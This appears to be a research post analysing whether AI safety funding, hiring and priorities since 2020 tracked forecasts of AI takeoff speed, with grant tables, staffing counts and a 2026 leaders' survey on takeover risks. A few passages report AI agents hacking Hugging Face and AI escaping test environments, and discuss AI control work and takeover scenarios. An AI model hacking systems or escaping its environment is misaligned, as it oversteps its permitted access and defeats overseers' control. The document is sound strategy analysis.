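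Suppose there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff soon. A loud public warning would raise the chance of getting emergency powers by 10 percentage points. If no fast takeoff follows, it would lower the chance of passing later reforms by the same amount. The warning is worthwhile only if the emergency powers would do more than about 2.3 times as much good in a fast takeoff as the reforms would do otherwise. If a more careful warning gave the same boost to emergency powers but lowered the chance of later reforms by only 4 points, it would be worthwhile even if the powers and the reforms did equal good.

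Honest warnings about takeoff will often look wrong. If the chance of takeoff is 20% each year, there is a 51% chance that it won't happen within three years. Advocates who state the probability at the start can point to it later, though opponents may still quote the warning without the number. Predicting a date is especially risky, because forecasts can change quickly, as the AI Futures Project's did in November 2026.

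Policy triggers let advocates warn of a sudden takeoff without giving a date. They can ask for emergency powers that take effect if AI automates more than half of AI research, and support ordinary audits and liability until then. If AI takes ten years to reach that threshold, they haven't made a false prediction. The condition has to be specific enough for an outsider to check. If companies pass the threshold and research barely speeds up, that is evidence for a slower takeoff, and advocates should acknowledge it.

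## Whether funding and hiring followed takeoff expectations since 2020

If beliefs about takeoff speed guide the field, they should affect funding first and hiring soon afterwards. A funder who changes their mind about takeoff can move money in the next round of grants, whereas policy advocates have to persuade a government before a forecast changes anything.

Showing that funding and hiring followed takeoff expectations requires evidence that forecasts of takeoff speed changed at a known date, and that the mix of grants or jobs then moved toward work suited to the newly favored speed. It also requires a reason to connect the two changes, such as a funder's own explanation or a pattern that other causes wouldn't produce. A rising budget isn't enough, since a donor who gets richer may give more to everything.

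If the field came to expect a faster takeoff, it would put more into emergency procedures and safeguards for existing models and keep more money available to spend within days, whereas expecting a slower one would shift spending toward regulators, treaties and training. Funders whose timelines have shortened would also favor work that finishes soon, so a rise in quick projects could result from either shorter timelines or expectations of a faster takeoff.

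### Takeoff forecasts from 2021 to 2026

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Paul Christiano published a long series of debates about takeoff. Yudkowsky expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful with little economic warning, while Christiano expected it to visibly transform the economy first. In 2018 Christiano had defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

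Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't reach agreement, but they recorded a disagreement that events could test. Yudkowsky put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 above 16%, and Christiano put it below 8%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. If the two men's forecasts followed from their views of takeoff, this result should roughly double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. That condition is doubtful, because success in a mathematics contest is weak evidence of how fast the economy will change.

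Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three months at about 10%, shorter than one year at 25%, shorter than three years at 50% and shorter than ten years at 80%. These figures depended on how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI. With a median requirement 100,000 times lower, the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year rose to about 40%. In this model, anyone who learns that AI is easier to build should expect both earlier AI and a faster takeoff, which makes it harder to tell which of the two beliefs a funder has acted on.

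The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts most often. Its model for *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, started from an AI that could replace a company's programmers. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gave to research then took about 70% as long as the one before. In the median case of its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if the only improvement came from AI getting better at choosing experiments. Successive doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as much as in *AI 2027*. More chips and better coding would still speed up takeoff, but the median takeoff was slower than in *AI 2027*.

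| Forecast | Change in expected arrival | Change in expected takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* model, April 2025 | Starting point: superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 | Starting point |
| New model, December 2025 | Roughly three to five years later | Slower median |
| Update of August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Very fast takeoffs less likely |
| Update of November 2026 | Much earlier | Little direct change |

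In August 2026 the forecasters moved their arrival dates slightly closer but lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs, after allowing for the time it takes to train new models. Lifland partly offset that drop by raising an estimate of how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments.

Most of these revisions to takeoff came from better modeling rather than from events. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, expected little evidence about takeoff speed over the following year. A funder who followed the group closely would have had a modest reason to shift funding toward slow-takeoff scenarios in 2026. Lifland still estimated a 30% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance in under three years.

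### Surveys and prediction sites

Surveys of AI researchers show almost no change in beliefs about takeoff, even though timelines have shortened considerably. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares answers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. In all three years, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level, and the median chance of explosive technological progress within those two years was 20%. Between 2022 and 2023, the respondents' combined forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

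An older survey, from 2012–13, found much the same. Its report, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted online in 2025), gives a median estimate of a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years of human-level AI. The mean was 19%, so a minority gave much higher odds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were divided on whether AI that improves AI would lead to an explosion in capability.

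A user's question on the forecasting site Metaculus covers the time from an early form of general AI to the first superintelligence (casens, 2021, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). The median answer was 42 months in November 2024, 30 in July 2025 and 33 in late October. A similar question covers a superintelligence that answers questions (Metaculus, 2020, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*). Its median rose from 19 months in February 2025 to 22 in October.

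The two medians moved in opposite directions over roughly the same period, and both changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In July 2025, the middle half of answers to the first question ranged from 8 months to 10 years. New forecasters joined, so part of the movement may come from who was answering. None of these sources shows a large, datable change in takeoff beliefs since 2020 that funders could have followed.

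### Grants since 2020

No single set of figures covers the whole period, so the table uses funders' own totals where they exist and outside counts of public grants otherwise. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Year | Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No comparable figure | 5 | 5–6 |
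| 2021 | 82 | 19 | 5–6 |
| 2022 | 73 | 18 | 5–6 |
| 2023 | 46 | 33 | 5–6 |
| 2024 | 168 | 41 | 5–6 |
| 2025 | 351 | 35 | 1.2 |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 expected | 64 | 0.7 so far |

For scale, Toby Ord estimated that the whole world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

Coefficient's funding appears to jump in 2024 at least partly because the figures cover different things. The figures for 2021 to 2023 are outsiders' estimates of its AI safety grants. The later ones are Coefficient's own totals for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training researchers and supporting new groups. Technical safety alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

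The figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have a similar problem. The fund's own chart shows its giving rising from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024, but its grant announcements add up to a fall from $42 million to $24 million. Whether SFF's giving rose or fell in 2024 would have to be settled before linking it to a change in beliefs.

The table leaves out the FTX Future Fund, which gave between $19 million and $32 million to AI safety from February to August 2022. For a few months it was one of the field's largest funders, but it ended when FTX collapsed that November. Neither its grants nor its closure had anything to do with expectations about takeoff.

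### Changes in the mix

Grants for AI governance come closest to the pattern a change in takeoff beliefs would produce. They grew from $1.5 million in 2020 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. New rules and institutions take years to have an effect, so funders who came to expect a slower takeoff might well have spent more on them. Almost all of the growth through 2022 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, so the public attention that followed can't explain it.

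But the yearly figures leave out the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019, over five years, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Spreading that much larger grant evenly adds $11 million to each year, which reduces the rise between 2020 and 2022 from nearly sevenfold to about 70%. The field's total funding was also growing, and none of the grantmakers appears to have cited takeoff speed as a reason for the grants.

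Research moved from abstract theory toward experiments on real models. MIRI, which had led the theoretical work, turned from technical research to policy and communications. Papers on interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, by one keyword count. The shift fits a belief in gradual takeoff, since researchers who expect weaker systems to show the same problems as stronger ones can learn from today's models. A simpler explanation is that large language models gave researchers something to experiment on, whatever they thought about takeoff. Funding doesn't seem to have led the change, because recorded grants specifically for interpretability total only about $1 million. AI companies paid for much of the rest through their own teams.

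The third change, driven by governments, was a rise in funding for testing AI's dangerous capabilities. Recorded grants for this work were zero before 2024 and then reached about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. About $76 million of that came from government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU, though some of it is multi-year budgets rather than money already spent. Most of these bodies began work after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and after the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. Testing is useful whether takeoff is fast or slow, so this growth wouldn't be good evidence of a change in takeoff beliefs even if governments had been following the forecasts.

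### Staff and job postings

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time workers in the field from organizations' staff pages, LinkedIn and published work.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 |
| Non-technical share | 25% | 45% |

Part of this apparently large shift toward work that usually needs a slow takeoff is probably not real. The fitted growth rates in the analysis are 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Working backwards from 2025 at those rates gives about 340 technical and 230 non-technical workers in 2022. That makes the non-technical share 40% in 2022, and it rises by only about 5 points by 2025. The original count for 2022 may have missed many people in policy.

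The fitted rates also have a weakness, because the method assumes that each organization has always been its present size. It counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers as 30 even in 2010, the year the company started. One reader noticed that revisions had consistently raised the figures for earlier years and suggested that the 2025 total might also be too low, with the true number 50 to 100% higher.

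*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 489 non-technical workers, about 195 of them at organizations or programs that began in 2023 or later. The European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart employ 85 of the 195. These workers are the most likely to owe their jobs to the public attention that followed ChatGPT.

On the technical side, three organizations classed as testers of AI models, all founded in 2023, have about 100 staff between them. The two classed under AI control, Redwood's specialty, have 11. Control work suits a fast takeoff, so the small number is some evidence that the field had not shifted heavily toward that scenario by 2025. But the count leaves out control researchers at AI companies and at organizations in other categories, and Redwood has since received over $70 million to expand.

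Job postings give a more frequent measure. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related postings a month on its job board in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Monthly postings rose throughout 2023, leveled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025. Nonprofits usually posted the most jobs, though companies and governments each briefly overtook them in early 2024.

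*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. If both analyses counted the same kinds of jobs, the board had about 125 postings a month from January 2025 onwards, roughly a fifth more than in 2024. Coefficient's spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled in 2025, so advertised hiring grew much more slowly than spending. This is partly because organizations need time to hire after they receive a grant. Higher salaries and computing power also use up money without creating new jobs.

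The analysis of 3,654 postings sorts jobs by required skills and type of employer, but some skills, such as a security engineer's, are useful at any takeoff speed. The mix of jobs also depends on what the board's editors choose to list. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its post *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that AI had improved faster than the author expected, which made work on AI seem far more valuable by comparison. The post links the change in listings to a change in belief, but that belief was about AI's recent progress, not about how long takeoff would last.

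### The reasons funders gave

Coefficient Giving attributed its growth in 2026 to shorter timelines and the prospect of many new donors, whose money it wants organizations to be ready to use. It gave a different reason for 2025, when its technical safety giving more than tripled: by early that year, better AI models had made experiments more productive, and the main shortage had shifted from promising research ideas to money and people. It responded with an open call for proposals and a simpler approval process, and made more than 200 technical grants. The call opened in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, so the scenario can't have prompted it.

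The same letter, from March 2026, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because creating new organizations takes far more staff time per dollar than expanding old ones. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its 2025 total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. In between, it had sped up its grantmaking, and its leaders had come to expect powerful AI sooner. Only one prominent takeoff forecast changed during those months. It was the AI Futures Project's, and it shifted toward a slightly slower takeoff.

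Takeoff research may also have become harder for Coefficient to act on. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of its longest-serving experts on AI strategy, left in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was glad to see such work continue elsewhere. But he saw a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and felt a growing need for staff who could turn one into the other. A funder could therefore accept a new takeoff forecast and still take a long time to change its grants.

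SFF's growth in 2026 came from a new donor, Dustin Moskovitz. In 2025, when Jaan Tallinn was its only funder, SFF recommended $34.3 million. In the 2026 main round, Tallinn supplied $34.1 million and Moskovitz supplied the rest. Tallinn's contribution to the main round therefore barely changed, whether or not his beliefs about takeoff did.

The Long-Term Future Fund had shrunk well before it closed. According to Manifund, it made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers wrote that it closed because other funders had begun to make the kinds of grants it once specialized in, its part-time managers had other work that seemed more valuable, and unusual grants created legal trouble for its parent organization. The manager also doubted that full-time grantmakers can change direction quickly, since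 past commitments and a lack of hands-on work hold them back. That would matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, but the manager raised it because of the coming wave of donations. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives a similar reason for creating the fund's successor, describing a bet that a lot of philanthropic money will arrive soon and that the field has too few organizations to use it.

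### Wealth, attention, incidents and stronger grantees

Donors' growing wealth explains some of the increase. Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. If its AI portfolio had kept pace, it would have grown from $168 million to about $252 million. Instead it reached $351 million. A little under half of the increase therefore matches the general growth in giving, and the rest was a deliberate move toward AI. In 2026 Coefficient also expanded its work on global health and farm animals, two causes that have little to do with takeoff speed.

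Public attention after ChatGPT is a good explanation for the new government institutes but a poor one for philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy's estimated AI safety giving fell from $73 million in 2022 to $46 million in 2023, when attention surged. Its giving rose sharply in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Attention may still have contributed indirectly by bringing more people into the field, who then had projects to propose.

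AI incidents could explain some spending in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August. But large grants take weeks to prepare. Coefficient announced its $160 million for Resolution in July after about six weeks of discussions, which probably began before the hack. Incidents seem to have had more influence on smaller programs. In September the data company Mercor committed $5 million to safety research and listed AI escaping from test environments among its interests. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that inspect one another, partly to catch such escapes.

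Many grantees can also use far more money than they could in 2020. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, a research training program. The program's first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains several groups of around 100 people each year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Epoch AI's latest grant averages about $23 million a year. The full grant is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years, so yearly support has grown at least 2.7-fold. Even a funder whose beliefs about takeoff hadn't changed would probably have given more as organizations like these proved themselves.

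Faster grantmaking is a more promising sign of preparation for a fast takeoff, though shorter timelines or a large increase in donations would also justify it. The combined budget of SFF's regrantors has grown from $4 million when the program began to about $20 million. Lightcone Commons first planned a grant round every three months and now aims for one every month. Emergency grants approved in advance, or contracts for computing power during a takeoff, would be clearer evidence of such preparation, but no AI safety funder appears to have announced either.

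### How large a shift to look for

The lack of a visible response is weak evidence that funders ignored takeoff, because the forecasts changed little. On Metaculus, the implied chance of going from early general AI to superintelligence within a year rose from about 25% in November 2024 to about 32% in July 2025. (The second figure assumes that the forecast runs smoothly between the published quartiles.) If returns to effort are logarithmic and the stakes are equal across scenarios, the share of total effort going to fast takeoff should rise by the same 7 percentage points. Seven percent of Coefficient's $351 million is about $25 million, roughly a third of its recent grant to Redwood. An increase of that size would be hard to detect even if Coefficient published its spending by takeoff speed.

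A much larger change in beliefs would be easier to see. If funders raised their probability of fast takeoff from 25% to 60%, the same rule would move over $120 million of that budget. No survey or forecast since 2020 shows such a change across the field, though individuals such as Christiano have changed their minds considerably. Beliefs about timelines have changed much more, so it isn't surprising that funders mention timelines more often.

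### What AI safety leaders wanted in February 2026

A February 2026 survey shows how some of the field's leaders wanted its effort to shift. Fifty-nine attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event for people working on threats to humanity's survival, agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, where AGI meant AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future by 2100 was 25%.

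The organizers asked whether the community should direct more or less effort to various risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Subject | Average answer |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship | +0.78 |
| Making the future better if humanity survives | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 people wanted more or much more work on AI-enabled human takeover. People whose median date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially toward less, a difference the average does not show. Timelines were only weakly correlated with estimates of overall risk (−0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

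When asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, persuading companies, and relations between the United States and China. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Most of the favored work takes a long time, so favoring it would make sense if respondents expected a slow takeoff. A wish to prevent human takeover would, if anything, suggest they expected a fast one, since a fast takeoff could give one company or government a sudden lead. The organizers didn't ask about takeoff speed, so the answers don't show which view respondents held.

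Invitations may have depended on sharing the organizers' outlook. One critic argued that most guests came from a single like-minded circle, representing perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety, and that the organizers had given them widely read memos urging more attention to human takeover. On this view, the survey partly measured how well the memos had persuaded people who already agreed with the writers. An organizer replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent and that many people probably answered the survey before reading them, but accepted that some had answered afterwards.

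Another critic worried less about the invitations than about averaging the views of a few influential thinkers with those of many other guests. This critic said the strongest dissenters from several groups should have been there, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. One attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

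The question on resources was also ambiguous. Some people may have assumed the total budget could grow, and so asked for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more work on one risk means less on another. Someone who assumed a fixed budget could give misaligned AI a negative score and still think it the most important risk. Given this ambiguity, the slight preference for less work on misaligned AI is too small to be strong evidence, but the preference for more work on human takeover is large enough that the wording probably doesn't explain it.

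### Preferences compared with spending

Coefficient's largest grants since the survey went mainly to the kind of work that respondents ranked low. Resolution and Redwood, which both do technical research on AI that might not behave as its developers intend, are due to receive about $230 million in total. That is nearly a quarter of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026, although $52 million of Resolution's money is conditional and Redwood's covers two years.

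The two can be reconciled. In February, before these grants, most respondents may have thought technical research was already well funded. In memos for the event, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money. A policy group can't absorb $160 million unless it can find experienced staff, however much people want it to grow. Coefficient's total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding may also leave out much of its policy work, which it has been strengthening. It recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

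Spending on AI-enabled human takeover is harder to check because no major funder publishes a total for it. The GTR AI Safety Fund covers concentration of power but hasn't said how much it will spend on that subject. SFF recommended an unexpectedly large sum in its Freedom Track, but it defines that track by values rather than by the risk a grant is meant to reduce, so the sum may not reflect concern about human takeover.

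Coefficient's choices are closest to those of the respondents with short timelines, who leaned toward more work on misaligned AI. The leader of its AI safety grantmaking has also come to expect powerful AI sooner. The median respondent's date for AGI, 2033, was only a year after the cutoff for short timelines, and many forecasts have moved earlier since February. If timelines explain the groups' different preferences, a new survey might find that many of the same people now favor more work on misaligned AI, even if none had changed their mind about how long takeoff will last.
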